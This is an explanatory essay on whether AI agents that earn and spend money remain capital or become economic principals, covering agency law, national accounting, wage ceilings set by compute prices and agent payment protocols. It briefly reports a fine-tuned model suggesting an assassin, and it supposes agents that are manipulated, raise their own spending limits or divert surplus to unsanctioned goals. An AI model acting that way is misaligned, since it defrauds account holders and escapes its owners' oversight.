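# When AI agents stop being capital and start acting as economic principals

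## What separates an economic principal from a tool

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages or making payments. Economists count software as capital, a produced asset that earns income for its owner, like a truck or an oven. That label fits AI agents less well than it fits a spreadsheet, because AI agents now hold spending accounts, agree to contracts, run small businesses and pay people for work. Bills in Delaware and Argentina would also let an AI agent manage a company.

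Software that earns money, spends some of it and keeps the rest may still be a machine that somebody owns, or it may have become an economic principal, a party that acts for its own ends. A principal owns, decides, keeps the gains and bears the losses. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI systems, states that current law treats AI as property that can neither hold rights nor bear duties. That doesn't settle the economic question, because a person can own a business without making any of its decisions, while somebody else runs it for years without owning a share.

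### Owning, working and keeping what is left

A food truck can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The truck and the griddle are capital. The cook supplies labor, which is work that a person sells for pay. If the owner authorizes the cook to order from a wholesaler in her name, the cook is also her legal agent. This means that the cook's acts within that authority bind her, so she owes the wholesaler for the order. The owner is a legal person, as every human is. If she sets up a company to hold the truck, the company is a second legal person, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

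Economists add two terms for what ownership brings her. One is residual claimant, the person who keeps whatever remains after paying all the costs. Fama and Jensen (1983) write in *Separation of Ownership and Control* that in most organizations, nearly everyone involved accepts a payment that is fixed or tied to measured performance, and the residual claimants take the difference between the uncertain income and those promised payments. The cook earns the same wage in July and January, while the owner may clear several thousand dollars in July and less than the cook's wage in January.

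She also has residual control, the right to decide everything about an asset that no contract or law has already settled. If a festival opens across town and no agreement says where the truck must stand, she decides whether it goes. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces this right to the power to keep other people away from the asset. In its example, a luxury yacht has a chef, a skipper and one rich customer. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that the customer values at 240, but the parties cannot write a contract in advance that fixes how they will share the gain. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer. The chef then expects a third of 240, which is 80, and doesn't learn the cuisine because that is less than the cost. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable,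 so the chef bargains only with the customer, expects half, which is 120, and learns the cuisine. The two cases differ only in who can keep the others off the yacht. An AI agent depends on a model, a server and usually a payment account, and whoever can cut it off from those has the same sort of power over it, however much the agent decides from day to day.

The same owner usually controls a firm's assets and has a claim on its profits. Hart and Moore note that the two can be separated, because a firm can buy a share of another firm's profits by contract without getting any say over its assets.

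### What "agent" means in law, economics and software

The common law defines an agent strictly. According to DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, one person must agree to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and the other person must assent. This control is essential. A principal can issue new instructions partway through or end the agent's authority, even where that breaks a contract. Employees count as agents, and so does an auction house that sells a painting for its owner. Both parties must be persons. *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, likewise begins its definition with "a person who performs services for another person".

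Economists use the word "agent" more loosely, as DeMott points out, for many relationships in which one party's conduct affects another's interests. A roofer is the homeowner's agent in this sense because the homeowner depends on work that is hard to check, even though the roofer cannot sign anything in the homeowner's name.

Software engineers use "agent" in yet another sense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives three properties of a technical AI agent: it plans and acts independently, runs without step-by-step human control, and pursues a goal with very little human intervention. None of these properties requires legal authority or personhood, and no AI system is yet a legal person anywhere. Blycha and colleagues are promoting a registration scheme they designed, but this part of their account is conventional. When Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal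 that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own misstatements, the tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses Google's Deep Research to show how an AI agent differs from ordinary software. A search engine retrieves articles for an economist, who still does the reasoning. Deep Research takes a request in plain language, searches the web, evaluates what it finds and writes a report, without anyone overseeing each step. Even so, the paper reserves the word "principal" for whoever deploys the agent, whether a shopper, a firm or a platform.

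### From production tool to economic agent

The tool framing works well for software that runs only when a person uses it. A firm adopts the software, output or employment changes, and economists measure the change. Most economic research on AI has taken this form, studying adoption, effects on jobs, and growth.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that research on AI as a production tool no longer covers the subject, because developers are aiming at systems that can take a very general instruction and work out the rest. The paper cites a test proposed by the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI must turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. A system that managed this would have to deal with suppliers and customers, and research on production tools offers little help in predicting how it would behave as a buyer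 or a seller.

Hadfield and Koh caution against applying the standard economic model of a person to AI systems. The case for applying it is that developers build AI systems to optimize an objective, economists model people as optimizing one, and some experiments have found language models choosing much as textbook consumers do. But the evidence that language models have stable preferences is thin, and small departures from human behavior can grow large once many agents interact. Most importantly, nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimizing. Hadfield and Koh compare this difficulty to an incomplete contract, because a designer can't write a reward that covers every situation, just as an employer can't write a contract that does. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it then also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse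 hire an assassin.

Some of Hadfield and Koh's evidence is now out of date. The weak scores they also cited on tests of economic reasoning came from models of around 2024, and later models are far stronger. Their concern about objectives never depended on models reasoning poorly, and if anything it matters more in a system that is good at getting what it pursues.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) adds some experimental support. Its AI agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things of value, traded, gave one another temporary support and negotiated over access to opportunities. These results are a reason to study AI agents as decision-makers, but they are much weaker evidence of anything like ownership, because the experimenters built the scarcity into the environment and nothing the agents traded belonged to them outside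 it. Hadfield and Koh's claim is similarly limited. They use "economic agent" to mean a party whose choices economists need to explain, and they leave open whether the law should tie each agent to an accountable human or organization or make it a legal person.

### Five questions

Five questions distinguish the roles that the word "principal" combines: who holds legal title to the assets and money in use, who decides, who keeps the surplus, who bears the loss, and whose goals the activity serves.

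| | Holds title | Decides | Keeps the surplus | Bears the loss | Ends served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | Vendor | Vendor, through fixed rules | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor's |
| Employee | Employer | Employee on details, employer overall | Employer | Employer | Employer's, in return for a wage |
| Hired fund manager | Investors, often through a fund | Manager | Investors, less a fee | Investors | Investors', if the manager is loyal |
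| Company | The company itself | Directors and managers | Shareholders | Shareholders up to their stake, then creditors | Mainly shareholders' |
| AI agent with a spending limit | Account holder | AI agent, within the limit | Account holder | Account holder | Account holder's, if the agent works as intended |

The vending machine is a pure tool. It sells snacks with nobody present, and the vendor still appears in every column.

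The employee's row looks surprisingly similar to the AI agent's, but it doesn't show what the employee gets from the work. The cook serves the truck owner's ends during a shift to earn a wage, which is the cook's own to spend, save or lose, and the cook can quit. An employee is an economic principal who has sold some hours, whereas the AI agent in the last row has no wage and nothing of its own to spend one on. AI agents are therefore comparable to workers in the tasks they do, but not in earning and spending money.

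A fund manager is a closer parallel. The manager picks the investments, and the investors take the gain or the loss. Fama and Jensen argue that arrangements like this survive partly because decisions are made in stages: someone proposes a course of action, someone approves it, someone carries it out and someone checks the result. When managers don't bear the losses, organizations tend to separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from the people who approve and check them. An AI agent with a $200 spending limit fits this pattern quite well. The agent finds a purchase and makes it. The account holder has approved purchases within the limit in advance and can check the statement afterwards. The agent's authority comes entirely from the account holder, as *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out for AI agents operating online accounts in general.

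A company is unusual because it holds title itself. Blycha and colleagues trace this to *Salomon v Salomon*, an 1897 case in which Britain's highest court treated a company as a person separate from its shareholders. Yet a company acts only through its directors and officers, who can be personally liable for what they do. Under limited liability, shareholders do not normally have to pay the company's debts, so creditors bear any loss beyond the shareholders' stake.

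An AI can therefore make decisions about property it doesn't own, as many people already do. How much it decides is a separate question. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* distinguishes setting goals and limits, which is the principal's role, from autonomy in carrying out the work. A highly autonomous agent commits money to the option with the higher expected return without asking anyone, but someone else still chose its goal. Donnat draws the line at an agent that can change its own permissions. For example, an agent that can raise its own $200 limit has taken over some of the principal's role.

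The question about ends is the hardest to answer from outside. Contracts and account records usually show who holds title and who gets the surplus, but no document shows what a trained model is optimizing. Hadfield and Koh note that a shopping agent might favor certain marketplaces because its design is biased or because a third party is manipulating it. It might also be misaligned, pursuing goals that neither its makers nor its users intended. In each case, the answers to the first four questions could stay the same.

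### An agent that sells market reports

Suppose a consultant sets up an AI agent to research, write and sell market reports. In a typical month the agent takes in $10,000. It pays $6,000 for compute, the rented processing power that runs its model, and $1,000 to a human who checks the reports for errors. Economists would ordinarily treat the $3,000 surplus as the consultant's income.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a similar business, an automated newsletter that gathers stories from the web, emails them to paying subscribers and collects the fees. Fagan compares it with a vending machine, which also sells unattended but needs someone to refill it, while the newsletter software produces its own stock. The software would keep publishing and charging even if the record of who owned the newsletter disappeared, so the fact that a business runs itself is poor evidence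 about who owns it.

In the report seller example, the consultant legally owns the account and set the goal. The agent chooses the topics, prices and customers. The checker gets $1,000 whether the month is good or bad, so the checker is not a residual claimant, and neither is the compute provider.

Now suppose the consultant leaves the surplus in the agent's account for three months, until it reaches $9,000. The agent has kept the money in the sense that it can hold and spend it, but the consultant can withdraw it at any time, much as the sole owner of a company can leave profits in the business without giving them up. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a piece of speculative design, includes an imagined owner whose agent pays for its own computing and sends the owner the surplus every Friday. All the money passes through the agent's wallet, the software that holds the cryptographic keys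 for moving digital money. The surplus belongs to the owner because the owner holds keys too.

If revenue falls to $6,500 in a bad month while costs stay at $7,000, the consultant normally covers the $500 shortfall. If the account is empty and the consultant has disappeared, the checker or the compute provider isn't paid in full. The agent doesn't bear the loss in either case, because it has nothing of its own to lose.

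*The Agent Economy* (2026) envisions AI agents as "genuine economic peers to humans", with their own assets and identities independent of any human operator. For the report seller to become such a peer, the consultant would have to lose the power to withdraw the $3,000. The $500 would have to come from funds that the agent owned and a court could seize to pay the checker, a condition Hadfield and Koh attach to legal personhood for AI. The agent would also have to spend the money for a purpose of its own, rather than one the consultant had given it.

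## How economists count AI, and where the count breaks

Economists sort the income from production by what it pays for. The European Commission's *Distributive Transactions* (2010), a chapter of proposed EU accounting rules, divides the value that production adds among labor, capital and government. Workers receive wages and benefits, and government receives taxes on production. The rest is capital income, which goes to whoever owns the buildings, machines and software.

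The value a business adds is its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. The agent that sells market reports takes in $10,000 a month and buys $6,000 of compute, so it adds $4,000. If the human checker is an employee, $1,000 of that is labor income and the $3,000 surplus is capital income. The $6,000 stays in the national total, because the compute provider spends it on electricity, technicians and chips or keeps it as profit, and statisticians divide it up there. (A consultant who trades without a company also earns part of the $3,000 by working, and statisticians then call the whole amount mixed income.)

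The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, and two recent US figures for it look like early signs of AI replacing them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported a record low in the government's main series for businesses. The second figure is pay and benefits divided by all domestic income. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this year may be the only one since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income.

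Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, explains why AI agents should lower labor's share. They are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations, and their price is falling quickly. Firms should therefore increase their use of agents by more than enough to offset the lower price, so that payments to capital rise relative to wages. But Prakken's own measure of labor's share shows no fall between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. His measure leaves taxes on production and imports out of total income because neither workers nor owners receive them. The exclusion matters because US customs duties have surged. Suppose businesses pay $60 in wages, earn $30 in profit and pay $10 in these taxes. With these taxes included, labor's share is 60%. If the taxes rise to $20 and nothing else changes, it drops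 to about 55%, although workers and owners split their $90 as before. Until someone makes the same correction for the later quarters, the record lows in labor's share are weak evidence about AI.

### Why AI falls under capital

An asset counts as fixed capital if it was produced and is used in production for more than a year. AI meets both conditions. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the international rules for national accounts, classifies an AI system as a special type of software, even when the system includes data and hardware, because the software controls the system. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the revised rules without a vote in its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025).

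The draft chapter notes that an AI program that learns may get better with use, whereas machines normally wear out or go out of date. It would let statisticians account for this by assuming a longer service life. Unlike a worker who improves on the job and can ask for a raise, a program that improves only becomes a more valuable asset for its owner.

Like other capital, AI has a rental price. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as a bundle of software, data and compute, which a firm either rents openly or pays for implicitly by tying up its own money. The rent has to cover the return the owner could have earned elsewhere and the value the asset loses. For instance, if a server costs $30,000 and loses 30% of its value in a year, and its owner could earn 8% elsewhere, the rent must come to $11,400 a year, or about $1.30 for every hour of the year,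 before electricity and staff.

Renting makes the income harder to trace. When a firm uses AI through a cloud subscription, the accounts usually record the fee as an input the firm has used up. As Bontadini and colleagues point out, the capital income then appears at the software company. The firm using the AI may show hardly any AI capital. The consultant is in this position. The $3,000 is a return on what the consultant owns, such as the agent's setup and its list of customers, while the return on the chips goes to the compute provider.

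Some economists think that "capital" misses what is different about AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls it "synthetic labor" because it takes over cognitive work, whereas earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) treat "artificial labour" as a separate input in the production function, alongside physical capital and human labor. It resembles labor because it does tasks that would otherwise need people, but investors can own it and buy more of it, as they can with capital. Adding to the stock of artificial labour always raises the income from which its owners save. Human labor income falls if artificial and human labor are close substitutes and rises if they are weak substitutes.

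*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes a ledger that would divide the value of each task among labor, autonomous software, robots, data and other capital, without making any algorithm a legal person. Listing autonomous software separately would help economists see how much of production AI accounts for, but the income attributed to it would still belong to an owner, as in Edhan and Hellman's model.

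### A ceiling on wages set by the price of compute

*Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu 2026) gives the strongest statement of the capital view. Zhu treats AI agents as a technology for turning compute into cognitive work, not as workers. Running another copy of an agent takes chips and electricity even if making the copy is free, so the supply of agents can grow only as fast as the supply of compute and the efficiency with which agents use it. This is Zhu's reply to the argument that, because copying an agent costs almost nothing, agents are an unlimited supply of workers and wages for the same work must fall to zero.

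From this Zhu derives what he calls the compute-anchored wage. On tasks where a person and an agent are interchangeable,

W ≤ λ · k · r_c

- W is the human wage per hour.
- λ (lambda) is the number of agent-hours that it takes to match one hour of human work. Above 1, the human gets more done per hour.
- k is the amount of compute that one agent-hour uses, in compute-hours.
- r_c is the rent for one compute-hour.

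If λ = 1.5, k = 2 and r_c = $3, matching an hour of human work takes 1.5 agent-hours, which use 3 compute-hours and cost $9. A worker who asks for $12 loses the task to the agent. If workers will do it for $7, the firm hires only workers and the ceiling has no effect. If the firm uses both, the wage must be $9, because otherwise the firm would save money by switching entirely to the cheaper one. The formula doesn't include the number of people who want the work, which is why Zhu concludes that the labor market no longer sets the price.

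At these values, the report seller's $6,000 buys 2,000 compute-hours, or 1,000 agent-hours. That replaces about 667 hours of a human writer's time. The agent's reports also need a $1,000 check. If a human writer's reports would not need one, replacing the writer really costs $7,000, and the ceiling rises from $9 to $10.50 an hour. Zhu's formula leaves out such supervision, which may be a large omission for agents that still make errors.

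The result also rests on strong assumptions. The agent and the human must be perfect substitutes on the task. Firms must compete for workers and for compute. A dominant compute provider that charges a markup would raise the ceiling. The ceiling also covers only the part of a wage that pays for output, and an employer may pay more for someone who can take legal responsibility or whom clients trust.

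Zhu relaxes the first assumption by using a standard measure of how easily one input can replace another. As replacement becomes harder, the price of compute affects wages less, and on some tasks better agents make people more valuable. In the paper's example, a paralegal spends about 80% of the job on tasks that agents can take over, such as extracting clauses from contracts. A senior litigator spends about 30% on such tasks and the rest on case strategy, clients and court. The paralegal's pay should come under downward pressure, while the litigator's may rise.

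Zhu also estimates the ceiling from 2024 and 2025 prices, at $1 to $10 an hour for a frontier model and 5 to 20 cents an hour for a small model on simple tasks. At 10 cents an hour, nobody would do the task for a living. The compute rents of $2 and $5 an hour are market prices, but the other inputs are much less certain. For λ, Zhu tries 0.5, 1 and 2 after citing studies in which AI saved people 14% to 40% of their time. Those studies measured people working with AI, so they are weak evidence of how many agent-hours would replace an hour of human work. The figures are best read as showing that the ceiling could be low.

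Other economists have found the same link between wages and the price of AI. In the model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wage of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI, even if the AI industry employs few people. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the long run in an economy where enough compute can do any kind of work. Wages there settle at or below the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. They stop growing while the economy expands with its supply of compute, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

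The two papers differ on whether wages themselves could approach zero. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually levels off above zero, which keeps wages positive. Zhu points out that if k keeps falling and rent stays the same, the ceiling falls with k. If k halved every year, the $9 ceiling would fall to $4.50 after one year and about $1.13 after three. Nobody knows how long k can keep falling, and cheaper agents may raise demand for compute enough to push up its rent.

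This arithmetic doesn't depend on who collects the rent for the chips. A firm compares the worker's wage with the cost of the agent, and that cost is the same whether the rent goes to a cloud company, a pension fund or a government. It would also be the same if an AI agent owned the chips and rented them out at the market rate. Zhu's bound is therefore good evidence about what happens to wages, but it can't show that AI must always be somebody's property. Zhu assumes this when he says that no household supplies agent labor and that its supply comes entirely from compute. An agent that could turn down work would complicate that assumption.

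### Three ways to book the same $3,000

In the simplest arrangement, a firm owns the agent. The $3,000 is the firm's operating surplus, which is capital income in the textbook sense. The firm's shareholders are $3,000 richer whether it pays a dividend or buys a new server.

In the second arrangement, an AI system manages a company and keeps the profit in the company's account, but a human owns all the shares. The company records $3,000 of saving, which makes its shares worth more. Even if the owner never looks at the books, they can sell the shares or replace the manager. The profit is still capital income because the human remains the residual claimant.

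*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a borderline version of this arrangement, in which AI systems would run corporations that humans own. It suggests that the owner of a successful one might pay the AI a "salary" by letting it use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals. Suppose the owner lets the AI use $300 of each month's $3,000. As long as the owner can withdraw the permission, the $300 is the owner's money and the salary is more like a perk. If the owner permanently gives up that power, no human has a claim on the $300 any more, but the status of the other $2,700 doesn't change.

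The third arrangement extends this to the whole surplus. Only the agent holds the keys to its wallet, and no person or company can withdraw the money or claim it in court. This is stricter than having no known owner. If the consultant dies, for example, the heirs may have a claim on the $3,000 even if they have never heard of the agent.

| | A firm owns the agent | An AI-managed company keeps the profit | No human has a claim |
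|---|---|---|---|
| Sales minus costs | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Entry in the accounts | Firm's operating surplus | Company's operating surplus, then its saving | A surplus with no owner to record |
| Whose wealth rises | Firm's shareholders' | Human owner's, through the shares | No human's |
| Who can redirect the money | Firm's managers and shareholders | AI manager day to day, human owner in the end | The agent |

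An economist could still calculate the $3,000 in the last column, because the sales and costs are the same, but the next entry has to name the party that receives it. National accounts assign every asset to an institutional unit, which Eurostat's *Institutional unit* (2021) defines as an entity that can own assets, incur liabilities and deal with others in its own right. In the United Nations' *Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, another draft chapter of the international rules, the only two main types are people in households and entities, such as companies, that law or society recognizes. The agent is neither, and if statisticians made an exception for it, the same software, unlike a truck, would appear both as an asset on a balance sheet and as the owner of that balance sheet.

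The agent's spending causes another problem. Suppose it uses the $3,000 to rent more compute and work on a puzzle that nobody asked it to solve. In the United Nations draft, consumption satisfies "human wants or needs", and companies other than central banks do not consume. A statistician would therefore have to record the purchase as a business cost or an investment. Both entries imply that the money helps produce something for somebody later, which this purchase does not do.

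### Foundations already hold wealth without owners

Placing the agent in a legal entity with no shareholders would solve the first problem, since the entity could own the software and receive the surplus. Such entities are common. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, and many universities are funded partly by endowments that belong to no individual. Under the United Nations draft rules, a non-profit institution can run a surplus, but those who founded, finance or control it can't take any of it.

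If a foundation owned the report business, it would receive the $3,000 as a dividend. Economists would call that capital income, although no human has a residual claim on the foundation. So the lack of a human owner is not enough to exclude the third arrangement from capital.

The usual reply is that humans still direct these bodies. Trustees decide what to buy and whom to fund, within the purposes a human founder wrote down. The money pays for scholarships, medical research and salaries, so it ends up with people even though no person owned it along the way.

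Replacing those people with AI in stages shows how much depends on them. A foundation could first let an AI agent choose its investments while the trustees keep the power to overrule it, which is ordinary fund management. The agent could then replace the trustees altogether, under a charter that requires it to spend everything on scholarships. No human would then own the money or decide where it goes, but the $3,000 would still pay students' fees. The agent would be running capital for human ends, so the accounts would work as they always have. They would stop working only if the agent could change or ignore the charter and spend the money on its own goals.

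Human trustees sometimes betray a charter too, but the money then goes to them or their friends, who spend it. National accounts can record this as somebody's income and consumption. An AI system in the same position could divert money without any human gaining from it. AI adds this possibility to the older problem of wealth without owners.

A defender of the capital category might object that foundations already serve non-human ends. Someone can leave a fortune to a bird sanctuary, and economists see no problem because the founder wanted the birds to have it. Likewise, a person who endowed an AI agent to do as it pleased would be satisfying a human wish. This argument works quite well for the original gift, but it is much less convincing for a surplus that the agent earns 20 years later and spends on a goal the founder never imagined. If that spending also counts as serving the founder,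 then no spending by anyone could fall outside the category.

### Can capital have ends of its own?

On one view, AI remains capital however autonomous it becomes. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models AI as a stock that loses value each year and forms part of the economy's total wealth, alongside traditional capital. Its assumptions explicitly cover an "autonomous agent" that replaces some or all human cognitive work. The case for this view is that "capital" describes where an input comes from. No matter how autonomous an AI system is, someone pays to produce it, it becomes obsolete, and more investment yields more of it.

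But origin has never been enough by itself. Education is also an investment that raises later income, and economists even call the result human capital. They still count a surgeon's salary as labor income, because the skill belongs to the surgeon and the money is the surgeon's to spend. An economist who keeps AI under capital is relying on ownership as well as origin. (Ownership can't settle everything either, since slaveholders legally owned people, and whether AI could be unfree labor depends on whether it should have rights.)

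The opposing view is that the category no longer fits AI once the surplus serves the AI's own ends. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, puts humans and machines on the same footing. Both absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, both supply services to production, and both behave in ways that economists can describe as if they had preferences. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes a simple version of the idea: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity." The conventional scheme, which Korinek aims to replace, treats humans as agents who consume, supply labor and have preferences. It treats machines as objects that absorb investment and supply capital services, and describes their behavior as technology.

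In this framework, total output equals what humans absorb plus what machines absorb. The agent's $3,000 of compute for its puzzle, which had no proper place in the national accounts, counts here as output that machines absorbed, and humans have $3,000 less of that month's output to use. Humans may still end up with more if the agent's work raised output by more than the agent absorbed. Korinek shows that machines compete with humans for resources when they are not very productive, but can support a larger human population when they are more productive. He adds that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness.

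The symmetric scheme includes too much. A food truck absorbs diesel and repairs, but existing economics already accounts for food trucks. Similarly, the electricity that keeps the report seller running is a cost of making reports, whoever owns the seller. An AI agent would be different if it spent the surplus on ends that no human gave it, but the scheme has no test for that because it describes a truck's upkeep and a person's dinner in the same terms.

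Treating AI as capital therefore works for explaining production and wages, however autonomous the AI is, and Zhu's bound shows how much it can explain. It fails as an account of who benefits only when no human has any claim on the surplus and the surplus serves the agent's own ends. Official statistics would not reveal this change, because the $3,000 would lower the labor share by the same amount in all three arrangements. If AI agents came to hold large surpluses, for instance by reinvesting their earnings, economists who counted all non-labor income as income for human owners would overestimate how much people were receiving.

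## How AI agents hold and spend money

The report seller's $3,000 must be held somewhere other than a bank account belonging to the agent. Before opening an account, a bank must identify the customer under "know your customer" rules, which governments impose so that investigators can trace laundered money and banks turn away people under sanctions. A human shows a passport, while a company shows its registration and names the people who own and control it. An AI agent has neither document, and because it isn't a legal person, it couldn't be a party to the account contract anyway.

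The rules cause problems even when the customer is human and only the spending is automated. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, points out that payment systems are designed for a human at the checkout and have little support for authority delegated to software. Lawyers and payment specialists met in June 2026 to discuss the problem, and Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records the conclusion that the law has no recognized framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Several participants thought the problem was less new than it sounds, because the law has already coped with automated trading.

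Payment companies have started to discuss "know your agent" checks. An executive at the Chinese payments group Ant told banks in September to prepare for them (Gordon, *Know your agent*, 2026). According to TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026), the three companies have begun work on a shared version. Even with these checks, a bank would need a human or a company as its customer.

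Developers get around the problem in two ways. They can have a person or firm with an ordinary account give the agent permission to spend from it. Or they can give the agent the keys to a wallet of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency. The tokens move on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Those computers check that each payment has a valid signature from the wallet's key, but they can't check whether a human or a program signed it.

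### Who holds the keys

A key is a long secret number. The software around the AI model reads the key from storage or uses another service to sign. The model itself doesn't normally hold the key.

In the simplest setup, the developer saves the key on the server where the agent runs. The agent, the developer and anyone else who can read the server's files can then spend the whole balance at any moment. A more careful developer leaves the key with a wallet company, which signs a payment only if it fits preset rules, such as a maximum of $20 a day. As long as the agent can't rewrite those rules, it still counts as a tool under Donnat's distinction.

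The strictest setup gives the agent no spending power. In May 2026, a tool called Base MCP began letting AI agents prepare transfers and other transactions on Base, a blockchain started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The user must still approve each one, as CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* explains. This is a sensible safety feature for a large transfer, but for a stream of one-cent purchases it defeats the purpose of having an agent make them.

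None of these setups changes who owns the money. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, describes the usual arrangement as an allowance, in which a developer puts stablecoins (typically the dollar token USDC) into the agent's wallet and the agent spends them without asking about each purchase. The developer still owns the tokens, just as someone who gives a courier cash to buy supplies still owns the cash. If the developer destroyed every copy of the wallet's key except the agent's, the developer would probably still legally own the tokens but could not get them back.

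### Buying one cent of data with x402

Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 as an open standard that lets software pay for things over the web. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", a numbered reply that web servers can send. According to Visa's summary of its research on AI payments, engineers reserved this code in 1997 for a time when paying for a page would be as routine as loading it. But fixed card fees made such small payments uneconomic, and the web came to rely on advertising.

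Suppose the report seller needs today's copper price and a data provider charges one cent for it. Coinbase sets out the exchange in nine steps, and PayAI's *x402 Reference* shows what the messages contain. With a few steps merged, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent asks the provider's server for the copper price.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts. The amount in PayAI's example reads 10000, which means one cent because USDC counts in millionths of a dollar.
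3. The agent signs an authorization that names the payer, the payee, the amount and a time window (65 seconds in the example). It also contains a random number, so that nobody can use the same authorization twice. The agent then repeats its request with the authorization attached.
4. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks and submits payments for sellers. The facilitator tests the signature, confirms that the wallet holds enough money, compares the terms with the seller's price and simulates the transfer.
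5. If everything passes, the server looks up the copper price and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, and one cent moves to the provider's wallet.
6. The server sends the copper price and a confirmation.

The facilitator can't send the cent to someone else or take more than a cent, because the signature covers the payee and the amount. The x402 Foundation, which maintains the standard, only accepts payment methods in which neither the facilitator nor the seller can move funds except as the buyer intends. Until step 5, the cent belongs to whoever funded the wallet, and afterwards it belongs to the data provider.

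No human reviews any of the six steps. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM, Hodge (2026) observes that there is no room for a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue between the agent's signature and the facilitator's submission. The steps also include no refund, so the agent has still paid even if the copper price is wrong.

### Buying a ticket under an AP2 mandate

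An x402 signature proves that someone or something used the wallet's key, but not that a person wanted the purchase. Proof of that intent may matter much more to a merchant selling a $180 ticket than to one selling a cent's worth of data. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide this proof and has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. Version 0.2, which PPC Land dates to April 28, 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

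AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an AI agent may buy, for whom and up to what amount. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for it.

Suppose the consultant wants a ticket to a trade fair that will sell out within minutes, and will pay up to $200.

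1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which state limits because no particular purchase exists yet: one ticket to this fair, at most $200, with an early expiry date. The drafts also contain a public key, which others will use to recognize the agent's signature.
2. The consultant reads the terms on a screen that runs ordinary code with no language model behind it, signs them and goes to bed.
3. When sales open, the agent fills a basket. The merchant returns a signed checkout for one ticket at $180.
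4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact checkout. They include a hash, a short code computed from the checkout's contents, so any later change to the item or price would show up as a mismatch.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the consultant's payment details. The provider compares the purchase with the limits that the consultant signed and releases a credential for it.
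6. The merchant makes its own comparison using the Checkout Mandates, its payment processor charges the consultant, and the agent collects receipts.

With the consultant awake, the procedure is shorter: the screen shows the $180 checkout and the consultant signs it directly.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires every check to run in conventional code that gives the same answer each time, even if the merchant also uses AI. At the June roundtable, participants wondered what would happen if a consumer set a maximum of £200 and the agent found the product for £202. A merchant following AP2 has to refuse that sale. But the checks don't cover whether the agent chose well within the limit, so if the consultant forgot to specify the day, a ticket for the wrong day passes every check.

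The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw, but the specification leaves disputes to others, and contract law determines who is bound by the purchase. AP2 doesn't hold or move money. The $180 stays in the consultant's account, or on their credit card, until the processor makes the charge. A buyer could also combine the two standards. Clifford Chance's notes mention a demonstration in which an agent used AP2 to find something and x402 to begin the payment.

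### Tabs, cards and accounts for agents

The payments company Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain for payments, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in mid-March 2026, with contributions from Visa. According to the data company Dune, an agent authorizes a spending limit at the start of a session and then makes many small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each. CryptoSlate counts two blockchain transactions per session, one to open it and one to settle. If the report seller opened a $5 session and ran $3 of queries, the provider would receive $3 and the other $2 would still belong to the consultant. MPP can also settle through cards. The difference between MPP and x402 is shrinking, since Coinbase now lets x402 sellers authorize a maximum and charge only for what the buyer uses, or settle payments in batches.

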